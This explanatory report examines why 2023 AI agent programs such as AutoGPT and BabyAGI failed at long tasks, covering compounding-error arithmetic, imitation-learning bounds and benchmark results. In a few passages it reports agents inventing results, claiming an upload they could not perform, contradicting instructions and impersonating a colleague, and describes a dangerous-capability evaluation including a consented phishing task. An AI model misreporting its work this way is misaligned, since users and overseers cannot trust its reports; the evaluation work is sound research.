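# Why chained AI agents failed at long tasks, and what improved them

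## The autonomous agent programs of 2023 and how they performed

An autonomous AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, with the model choosing each step. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two such programs, became famous within weeks of their release in spring 2023. Both ran OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 in a loop. They mostly failed to finish long projects unsupervised, such as building a website or researching a market, though many people had expected them to. The usual explanation is that a small chance of error at each step compounds over a long chain.

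### Models, context and tools

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It takes in a text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so every prompt has to include the goal, the instructions and the results of earlier work. The prompt and the answer together must fit within a limit called the context window. One common version of GPT-4 in 2023 had a window of about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, which a long project soon exceeds.

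A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a second program, the scaffold, which prompts the model in a loop, manages its memory, and runs its tool calls. A tool call is a command in an agreed format, such as a web search or a piece of code to run. The scaffold pastes the result of each call into the next prompt. An agent is the model and the scaffold together, and a step is one unit of the agent's work that can be right or wrong, such as a single action.

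### The loops

Most of these scaffolds descend from a pattern that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a few months before AutoGPT. At step *t* the model receives a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), which contains every observation and action so far, and produces the next action *a*ₜ. ReAct adds free text, called a "thought", to the permitted actions. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation, but it joins the context and so influences what the model does later. In a question-answering task, the model might write that it needs to look up a person first, issue a search, receive the opening sentences of a Wikipedia article, and then write another thought to begin the cycle again.

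ReAct did well on short tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, it beat systems trained on many examples by 34 percentage points. A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributed the success in such tasks to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the problem at hand, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. The original paper also contained warnings for anyone planning to run the loop for hours. When Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of failed question-answering runs, 47% were reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions. They also stopped those runs after seven steps because allowing more did not improve the results.

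AutoGPT (then written Auto-GPT) ran for dozens of steps. In *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, Kahn (2023) reports that Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small Edinburgh software company, put it online on 30 March 2023. The user gives the agent a name, a role and a short list of goals. The scaffold inserts these into a long, fixed prompt, which Weng (2023) reprinted in *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents*. The prompt lists twenty commands, including searching Google, reading a web page, writing a file, running a Python program and starting a helper agent. It also includes a short-term memory limit of about 4,000 words and instructions to save anything important to files at once and not to ask the user for help.

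The model must answer in a fixed format: a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan, some self-criticism and a command. The scaffold extracts the command, asks the user to approve it, runs it and adds the result to the record. The user can also approve the next hundred commands in advance. The whole record will not fit in the context window, so the scaffold also keeps it in a vector database, which stores each passage as a list of numbers and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to those for the current step. The cycle repeats until the model issues the "task complete" command.

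BabyAGI is smaller, at about a hundred lines of code. Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle venture capitalist, wrote it and modeled it on his own working day. He explained in Fast Company's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* that he starts on the first item of his list in the morning, adds tasks during the day, and reorders the list at night. The user gives the program an objective and a first task, and it then repeats the following steps.

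1. The scaffold takes the first task off the list.
2. It prompts the model to carry out that task. In the version that LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* documents, this prompt contains the objective, some previously completed tasks and the current task.
3. It stores the result in a vector database.
4. It calls the model again with the objective, the latest result and the open tasks, and gets back new tasks.
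5. It calls the model once more to put the whole list in a new order, then returns to the start.

*What is BabyAGI?*, by Belcic and Stryker, calls the parts an execution agent, a creation agent and a prioritisation agent, as is usual, but a language model does the work of all three, under different prompts. Nakajima's original version had no tools, so "executing" a task meant writing text about it. In the example in LangChain's *BabyAGI* documentation, the program without tools draws up a sensible list of tasks but gets no concrete results.

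### Promises and early experience

Nakajima told Kahn that his first idea was a company run entirely by GPT-4. Richards wanted to apply GPT-4 to problems that need long-term planning, which he thought existing models handled badly. His sample agent was a "Chef-GPT" that would develop and manage businesses to increase its net worth. The download page for Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* offered a program that would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". Developers responded at once. AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub on 21 April, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*. People posted videos of agents prospecting for sales or writing and debugging software, but these showed single successes and not how often the agents failed.

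A reporter for Tom's Hardware tried both programs in their first weeks. In his most successful run, he told an AutoGPT agent, which he named WebSiteGPT, to make a three-page website for an invented web design firm, save the pages and stop. The site needed a home page, a contact page and a privacy policy stating that the firm collects and sells no user data. After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, the agent had produced the three files. But on the home page it praised a team of experienced developers that nobody had mentioned, and in the privacy policy, contrary to its instructions, it listed personal information that the firm might collect, including names, addresses and browsing behaviour. The agent also proposed uploading the site to a server for which it had no login, and in a later "thought" it referred to its successes with the transfer.

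The chain was only partly at fault. GPT-4 would probably have invented a team of developers in reply to a single prompt too, since it had almost no facts to work from. But as the reporter observed, a person using a chatbot sees the bad draft and supplies the missing details, whereas AutoGPT kept building on it. A human designer would have come back with questions. AutoGPT's standing prompt ruled that out. Its developers chose this design, and Weng describes another program from the same months, GPT-Engineer, that had the model ask the user clarifying questions before it wrote any code. AutoGPT users could type feedback at the approval prompt, but they had to notice what was missing themselves.

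BabyAGI failed in a different way. The same reporter asked for five how-to articles on Windows 11. The program listed five topics and wrote the first article, then replaced the list and began again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. It kept doing this until he stopped it. This can easily happen because the model rewrites the task list in every cycle, sees finished work only if the database search retrieves it, and has no test in the basic loop for whether the objective has been met. Other users had the same trouble. Sully Omar, a developer in Vancouver, told Fast Company that his agent set out to research the market for waterproof shoes and drifted off to shoelaces. He said agents could not tell that they had already done something and were going in a loop.

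Agents that went in a loop ran up costs because OpenAI charged for every call. In *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, Xiao (2023) calculated that a step filling an 8,000-token window, four fifths of it prompt and one fifth answer, cost about $0.29 (6,400 tokens at $0.03 per thousand plus 1,600 at $0.06 per thousand). A small task, which he roughly estimated took 50 steps on average, would therefore cost $14.40. This estimate is on the high side because not every step fills the window, but it also leaves out the cost of failed runs, and Xiao cites users whose agents had been looping all night.

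### What the tests of 2023 measured

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested how close agents were to surviving on their own, which would mean earning money, renting computers, installing copies of themselves and adapting when a plan fails. The study came from ARC Evals, a research group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The researchers built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. All four could run commands on a computer, and three could also browse the web and hand subtasks to fresh copies of the model. Each agent attempted each of 12 tasks once, for a total of 48 runs. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to retraining a language model to handle longer texts. Human overseers checked risky actions and overrode the models' refusals, because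 the study was meant to measure ability rather than willingness.

Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, on only four tasks. All four agents found the password, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the ten most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks. The researchers found that agents often wrote plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but failed to get past difficulties. For one agent, more than half of the failures ended in a repetitive loop. Agents also invented results, or blamed a valid password for a mistake in their own code.

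One run shows how an early mistake can affect later steps. The agent's task was to obtain a student's Harvard login with a fake email (the student had consented, and the researchers intercepted the messages). It delegated the background research to a copy of itself but didn't mention that the student was at Harvard. The copy researched someone else with the same name, so the agent wrote an email tailored to the wrong person. It then built an unconvincing imitation of the login page and finally got stuck clicking the wrong element on a web host's sign-up form. The run took more than a hundred actions, most of them after the initial mistake.

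The study ran each agent only once per task, so its success rates are rough. Kinniment and colleagues also warned against treating them as an upper limit, because better scaffolds, further training or larger models could each produce more capable agents.

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) tested AutoGPT itself on *GAIA*, a benchmark of 466 questions that are simple for people but tedious, each with one short answer that a program can check. A typical easy question asks for the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial on a government website. Level 1 questions take up to about five steps, Level 2 roughly five to ten, and Level 3 any number. People took between 6 and 17 minutes per question and got 92% right. GPT-4, using plugins (add-on tools) that the researchers picked by hand for each question, got 15% right and solved nothing at Level 3.

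AutoGPT chose its own tools, and Mialon and colleagues called its results disappointing as well as slow. Scores by level appear in *Eliza* (2025), a paper on a later agent program:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.68% | 1.89% | 0% |
| AutoGPT | 15.05% | 0.63% | 0% |

On these figures, the loop helped a little with the shortest questions and not at all with longer ones, although the gap at Level 2 is a handful of questions at most. Scores fell from level to level, as they would if errors multiplied, but this is weak evidence that errors did multiply, because the higher levels also require more kinds of tools. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) reported similar results on another benchmark in *WebArena*, which set 812 tasks on working copies of shopping, forum and software sites. Their best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, against 78.24% for people.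 The researchers suspected that the models lacked the ability to explore actively and to recover from failure.

These scores are out of date. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an agent built on Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 64.8% of GAIA's public questions. That model dates from May 2025, and newer ones have since replaced it.

The records of 2023 do not establish whether the early programs failed because of chaining itself, the model, or the scaffold around it. In the phishing run, one omission at the start ruined much later work, which suggests that long chains are fragile in themselves. The model also mattered. Kinniment and colleagues ran a pre-release GPT-4 and the released version in almost the same scaffold, and the released version completed a few more tasks, though it also had a longer context window. Some faults were in the scaffold, such as AutoGPT's ban on asking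 questions and BabyAGI's repeated rewriting of its task list.

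## The arithmetic of compounding errors and what it assumes

The case for blaming the chain itself, whatever the model or the scaffold, rests on a short calculation. Suppose that a task takes *n* steps, that an agent gets each step right with probability *p* (its step accuracy), and that one mistake ruins the result. The agent gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, three with probability *p* × *p* × *p*, and all of them with probability

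P(success) = *p*ⁿ

At a step accuracy of 95%, this gives a success rate of about 60% on a ten-step task and 8% on a fifty-step task, which was Xiao's rough estimate for the length of a small AutoGPT job. An agent with that accuracy looks competent to anyone who watches it for a few minutes, but by this arithmetic it would fail most jobs of that length.

### The step horizon

The same formula gives the length of task that an agent can finish at a chosen success rate *s*. Setting *p*ᴴ = *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives *H* ln *p* = ln *s*, and so

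*H*ₛ = ln *s* / ln *p*

This is Proposition 1 in Sinha, Arun and colleagues' *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They call *H* the horizon length, but this report calls it the "step horizon" to distinguish it from horizons measured in hours or minutes.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 95% | 14 | 4 | under 1 |
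| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

The figures are rounded. The 80% horizon is always a little under a third of the 50% horizon, however good the agent is, because ln *p* cancels in the ratio. The 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon.

### LeCun's argument about tokens

The best-known version of the argument is about tokens rather than actions. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a New York University professor, presented it on 24 March 2023, six days before AutoGPT's release, at a debate listed in NYU's *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides of a later Harvard lecture, shows a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. If *e* is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the smaller tree, an answer of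 *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is the same formula with *p* = 1 − *e*. At an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens, or roughly 50 words. LeCun concluded that auto-regressive language models, which produce one token after another, are "doomed", and that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

In a March 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called the independence of errors, the main assumption in his argument, "a very strong assumption". By September 2025 the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In the interview, he also addressed the objection that training will reduce *e*. He said developers can train a model on the 80% or so of questions that most people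 ask, but the remaining questions are so varied that no training set could cover them.

The argument is stronger if errors are not independent. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes a version by the commenter Razied. When a language model generates text, its input soon includes its own output, which differs slightly from the human writing in its training data, and the difference grows with every token. In a chess commentary, the model may write that a player has lost the queen when the queen is still on the board. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the model has no examples of how to continue after one. It continues as if the queen were gone, and its moves stop making sense. Texts that make sense are also a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so a model that has stopped making sense is unlikely to start again by chance.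 On this account, the error rate *e* rises with length, and a calculation that uses its starting value overestimates the chance of success.

Razied thought the solution would be an enormous collection of models' mistakes and their corrections, which nobody was likely to produce. But unlike LeCun, who blamed generating one token at a time, he blamed learning by pure imitation. His explanation allows another solution, which is to train a model on the results of its own actions so that it encounters its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues note that developers can now train language models this way, by rewarding them for good results.

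Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, identified another limit to the argument. They considered a task with a single correct response of *L* tokens. If the model gets the next token wrong with probability ε whenever everything before it is right, it reproduces the response with probability of about (1 − ε)ᴸ. They pointed out that this describes a model that may know the right plan but slips while carrying it out. For such a model, a scaffold that checks for mistakes and backs up after each one might be enough. They were more worried that training on next tokens can fail to teach the plan at all, in which case no amount of checking would help. That kind of failure comes from the model itself and has little to do with the length of the chain.

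### Four premises

To get from an error rate per step to *p*ⁿ, one has to grant four things:

1. Every step is necessary, so one wrong step spoils the result.
2. The chance of error is the same at every step.
3. Errors are independent. A mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely.
4. Errors are permanent. The agent never repairs one.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors in real systems are constant, independent and permanent. The formula also assumes that every step is necessary, which he does not list and its users seldom state.

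### Whether every step is necessary

For tokens, this premise is plainly false. An answer with "big" where the model might have written "large" is just as correct. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore replaced the single error rate with two:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*ₖₑᵧ)ᵏ × (1 − *e*ₙₒₙ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here *k* is the number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and *e*ₙₒₙ is the much lower error rate of the rest. In a measurement they cite, only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended noticeably on distant context. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, the answer is correct about once in 23,000 tries. If only 90 of the tokens carry that risk, it is correct about 40% of the time.

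If 9% of tokens matter at every length, though, an answer twice as long has twice as many of them, and success still falls exponentially, only about eleven times more slowly. The decline is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens, *k*, grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues conjecture that it does, because even a book-length argument may depend on a limited number of decisions. If *k* stops growing at some point, reliability stops falling too. They acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and both error rates on one benchmark, so these curves are theoretical and not fitted to data. The 9% figure is also an imperfect measure of which tokens matter, because a misplaced minus sign may depend only on the line above it and still ruin a calculation.

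Agents' actions are more consequential than single words, but many tasks have more than one route to success. An agent looking for the enrolment figure of a clinical trial might find it in a government register or in the published paper. If each route takes ten steps at 95% accuracy, each works about 60% of the time. If the routes fail independently, and the agent notices whenever the first fails and tries the second, its success rate rises to 84%. Some tasks also have parts that can fail separately. In the Tom's Hardware test, the invented team of developers spoiled the home page but not the contact page, yet *p*ⁿ would count the whole run as a failure. The phishing run in Kinniment and colleagues' study, with its one early omission, fits the formula better.

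LeCun's tree contains every correct answer, so a different wording or route to one doesn't count as an error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens under a rule of this kind, which counts a step as right whenever success is still possible after it. The probabilities then multiply correctly by definition, but nobody can tell from a step alone whether it was right. Measuring *e* would require knowing whether the run could still succeed, which is what the formula was meant to predict. A mistake that the agent can still repair also doesn't count as an error under this rule. No counterexample can then refute the formula, and LeCun's conclusion depends entirely on whether *e* stays above some fixed level as answers get longer, though on his slide he treats it as a constant.

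The result also depends on what counts as a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of the run's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, the renaming and the misdirected message. So *n* could be 98 or 2, and most of the 98 actions resulted from the failure. The paper therefore separates the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, since a task that requires twenty operations can take eighty if the agent repeatedly fails. A graph of success against the number of steps taken would slope downward partly because failures make runs longer.

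A step accuracy means little unless its author says what a step is, because the figure changes with the unit. Ten actions at 99% accuracy each make one stage at about 90%. To finish a 50-step AutoGPT job half the time, an agent needs 98.6% accuracy per step. If each step produces 1,600 tokens, as in Xiao's cost estimate, the same agent can make only about one fatal error per 115,000 tokens.

### When the other premises fail

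An exact version of the formula needs neither a constant error rate nor independence. Both Lin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues give it:

P(success) = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ)

λₜ is the hazard rate, the chance of failing at step *t* given no failure so far. If it is the same at every step, the product reduces to *p*ⁿ.

Long tasks fail more often than the early steps would suggest if the hazard rate rises during the task, and less often if it falls. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that mean step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rate rises. However, the average appears to include runs that had already gone wrong, which weakens the evidence. Some of the decline may be the result of a first error rather than a rising chance of making one.

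Error rates can also vary from step to step without any trend. For a given average accuracy, this variation always lowers the chance of a perfect run, so the formula overestimates success when it uses the average. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on a puzzle about swapping two blocks of pieces on a board. The models made almost no errors on most moves but failed more than half the time on a few hard ones. If a 168-move puzzle had three moves at 50% accuracy and the rest at 100%, the average step accuracy would be 99.1%. The formula would then predict a success rate of 22%, but the true rate would be 12.5%.

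When errors depend on one another, the chain's success rate can be higher or lower than *p*ⁿ. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps whose outcomes depend on one toss of a fair coin. If both succeed on heads, each has an accuracy of 50% and the formula gives 25%, but the pair succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the pair never succeeds. When steps tend to succeed or fail together, *p*ⁿ is too pessimistic. This is likely where tasks differ in difficulty, since an agent may find every step of one task easy and every step of another hard. When Lin and colleagues tested chains of questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions.

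Errors that cause further errors can also make the formula too pessimistic, because they bunch together in runs that have already failed. For the same average accuracy, more of the other runs are then flawless. If a single error is fatal, later errors can't make the outcome worse, so Razied's snowball lowers the success rate only through small slips that don't end the run themselves but make a fatal mistake more likely later.

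If agents can repair errors, the success rate is usually higher than *p*ⁿ. In the simple model of *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), an agent that fixes half its errors without damaging correct work raises its effective step accuracy from 95% to 97.5% and its success rate on a ten-step task from 60% to 78%. Bad corrections can lower both rates.

Even with repair, the chance of success approaches zero as tasks get longer if each step carries some fixed chance of a fatal error. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* therefore says that every model must fall below any reliability target at some task length. The same is true of a person with a fixed chance of a fatal error at each step, and the argument doesn't establish whether the limit is 70 steps or 70 million.

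### Small gains in accuracy and longer tasks

Razied remarked that cutting the error rate in half "merely doubles" the length of text a model can keep coherent. Sinha and colleagues started from the same relation and drew a hopeful conclusion. When *p* is close to 1, ln *p* is approximately −(1 − *p*), so the 50% step horizon is approximately

*H*₀.₅ ≈ ln 2 / (1 − *p*) ≈ 0.693 / (1 − *p*)

The error rate is in the denominator, so halving it doubles the horizon. An extra tenth of a percentage point adds less than a tenth of a step at 90% accuracy. At 99% it adds about 8 steps, and at 99.8% about 350. For the horizon to start at one step and double *t* times, *p* has to reach 2 to the power −1/2ᵗ:

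| Doublings (*t*) | 50% step horizon | Step accuracy required | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 84.1% | – |
| 4 | 16 | 95.8% | 11.7 points |
| 6 | 64 | 98.9% | 3.2 points |
| 8 | 256 | 99.73% | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.93% | 0.2 points |

On a test of single steps, progress in the lower rows would look almost flat, even though the length of a feasible task quadrupled each time. Sinha and colleagues used this to argue against the view that shrinking gains on short tests mean AI progress is slowing. They pointed to METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI could finish had doubled about every seven months, and showed that diminishing gains in step accuracy could sustain such growth. Very high step accuracies are possible, at least on simple work. In one of their tests, GPT-5 could add more than 2,000 numbers correctly at least 80% of the time, which by the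 formula implies a step accuracy of 99.99%.

The calculation does not show that the error rate will keep halving. The gains in the table shrink in percentage points, but each row requires removing about three quarters of the remaining errors. Training may not remove some errors, such as those caused by ambiguous instructions. If these errors affect one step in a thousand, the 50% horizon cannot exceed 693 steps.

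It also does not show that better step accuracy caused the growth METR measured. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and converting that time into steps requires assuming how many steps an hour of work contains. Agents could also finish longer tasks because they repair more of their errors or choose better plans. The hopeful reading depends on the same four premises as the pessimistic one, and Sinha and colleagues call their derivation illustrative. In their own experiments, step accuracy fell as tasks got longer.

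## Whether the error rate stays constant during a task

The formula *p*ⁿ applies only if the chance of error is the same at every step. Long before AutoGPT, researchers in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's actions, had reason to doubt that the chance stays constant.

### The bound from imitation learning

An imitation learner is trained on recordings of an expert to predict what the expert would do next. If the expert is a careful driver, the recordings never show the car halfway off the road, so a learner that drifts there has no example of how to get back.

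Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much this can cost. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the reasoning in short form, for a task of *T* steps and a learner that errs with probability *e* in situations the expert would reach:

1. The learner makes its first error at step *t* with probability *e*(1 − *e*)ᵗ⁻¹.
2. In the worst case it never gets back on track. It then gets that step and every later one wrong, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 wrong steps.
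3. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore *eT* + *e*(1 − *e*)(*T* − 1) + … + *e*(1 − *e*)ᵀ⁻¹.
4. Since 1 − *e* is at most 1, this sum is no more than *e*(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1), or roughly *eT*²/2. It also can't exceed *T*, because the task has only *T* steps.

The average number of wrong steps is thus at most of the order of *eT*² or *T*, whichever is smaller. At an error rate of 1%, doubling a task from ten steps to twenty nearly quadruples the average number of wrong steps for a learner that never recovers, from about 0.5 to about 2. For a learner that recovers at once, the number only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2.

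In this argument the error rate stays at *e* until the first error, so the chance of a flawless run is still *p*ⁿ. Only the average accuracy over all runs falls. At an error rate of 1%, about 60% of runs would still be on track after fifty steps, and accuracy at the fiftieth step, averaged over all runs, would also be about 60%. A falling average is therefore poor evidence of a rising hazard rate. The quadratic growth in errors matters most for tasks that could survive an occasional mistake, because one mistake leads the learner to make many more.

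How much damage a mistake does depends on whether anyone can undo it. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) describes a method called DAgger, in which the learner acts, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action, and the learner trains on those too. If an expert who took over after a mistake could limit the damage to μ steps, DAgger replaces the *T*² in the bound with μ*T*. For a hundred-step task and a μ of 3, that is 300 instead of 10,000. But some mistakes can't be undone, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, asking an expert is no better than plain copying. Many experiments have found DAgger better in practice, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) cautions that they typically did not isolate the effect of the training objective, so the gains may not all come from better handling of long tasks.

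A language model that has learned only from human text is in a similar position to the learner in these proofs, and Razied's version of LeCun's argument is based on this similarity. But the bound describes the worst case, so experiments are needed to find out how much a real model's accuracy falls, and why.

### A long task with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of a hundred common five-letter English words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the right answers are 88 and then 57. Because the model is given every word and its number, any failure has to come from carrying out the steps.

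The researchers ran the task 100 times on each of seven open models from 2025. Four were sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and three were sizes of Google's Gemma3, with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of having gotten every total right.

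That fall alone doesn't show a rising error rate, because a constant step accuracy of about 95.5% would also bring the chance of a flawless run down to 50% at turn 15. The first step is also easier than the others, because adding a number to zero takes no arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues got better evidence by scoring each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, even when the previous one was wrong, so an early mistake didn't automatically lower the later scores. Accuracy measured this way still fell as the turns went by.

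The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers, so neither operation alone caused the decline in accuracy. Accuracy fell slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to do the lookup. A few errors were in formatting. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 sometimes wrote out the whole addition when the instructions allowed only the total, and the researchers marked this as wrong, but such errors did not explain the main result.

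### Longer contexts and earlier mistakes

By turn 100, the prompt is much longer and probably contains wrong answers that the model gave earlier. Either change could lower accuracy. To separate their effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones in the same format, choosing what share were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100.

When the record of earlier turns contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting value. The researchers attributed this loss to the length of the context, since the model had no mistakes to copy. As they raised the share of wrong answers in the record without making it longer, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

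The proposed explanation is that a language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text. This helps when the prompt contains worked examples, because the model follows their pattern. But after a long record of wrong totals, the most likely continuation is another wrong total.

Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest version of Qwen3 then available, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the record contained no errors. Their accuracy still fell as the researchers added errors to it. Increasing model size alone therefore removed most of the long-context degradation, at least over 100 short turns, but not the self-conditioning.

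Thinking removed the effect of earlier errors on later accuracy. Developers train a thinking model, with rewards for correct results, to reason at length before each answer. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were about as accurate when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, training on results may weaken the habit of continuing the text. Second, the setup deleted the model's reasoning from the record after each turn, so the model approached each turn afresh. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the model did not refer back to its earlier answers.

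This is encouraging for long tasks, but errors in the running sum are unusually easy to recover from. The record still lists every word, so a model can in principle recompute the total from the beginning. An agent that has deleted the wrong file or written to the wrong person has changed something outside its record, so it can't undo the mistake by ignoring its earlier output.

Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step, without the special training, did not remove the self-conditioning, but that test is less conclusive because the researchers had to write artificial reasoning for the earlier turns. Telling models to recheck their total at every turn helped some of them early on, but the rechecking later filled their context windows, and the thinking models made new arithmetic errors while doing it. Taking a majority vote among several answers gave a small gain. Showing the model only its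 most recent turns worked well, but this is possible because the task requires only the latest total, whereas most projects depend on earlier information.

Self-conditioning also cannot explain why flawless runs were so rare, because a model has no mistakes of its own to copy until it makes the first one. It matters in tasks where an agent could have repaired the first mistake, because it makes more mistakes likely before any repair.

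Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs on three agent benchmarks, using another team's notes on what had gone wrong. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. One WebShop agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough because the researchers searched for descriptions of repeated mistakes, and an agent may repeat itself because it doesn't know what else to do. No one altered the histories of these runs to test which explanation was right.

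### Many steps in a single answer

Thinking also let models do more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without thinking, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model built on DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100. Of the other thinking models, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

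Those counts are from 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all released newer models since. The counts are most useful for comparing models from the same months, which differed by a factor of 18 on a task that all of them could do in short form. A neural network could in theory learn to add a list all at once instead of step by step, so the researchers repeated the test with chains of small matrix multiplications, which most computer scientists believe cannot be shortened in this way. The models failed to multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but could multiply many more with it.

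### A simulated business

The running sum shows that length and earlier mistakes can each raise the error rate, but it is very different from the work that people wanted AutoGPT to do. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) came closer to that work by having language models run a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Each step is easy. The agent searches for wholesalers, orders goods by email, has a helper program stock the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and used about 25 million tokens.

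Vending-Bench was designed to measure coherence. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines coherence as acting consistently on one developing picture of the goal and the plan, without drifting or forgetting earlier commitments. The paper also points out that a long task need not involve a long context. In Vending-Bench, for example, the model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and could save anything older in a notepad and two kinds of database.

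The table gives each model's average across its runs, except in the worst-run column. Net worth includes unsold stock. One person who tried the task for five hours without preparation finished with $844.

| Model | Mean net worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped | Day memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
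| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, but in its best it tracked stock and daily sales throughout and detected that sales were higher at weekends, which the human player had missed.

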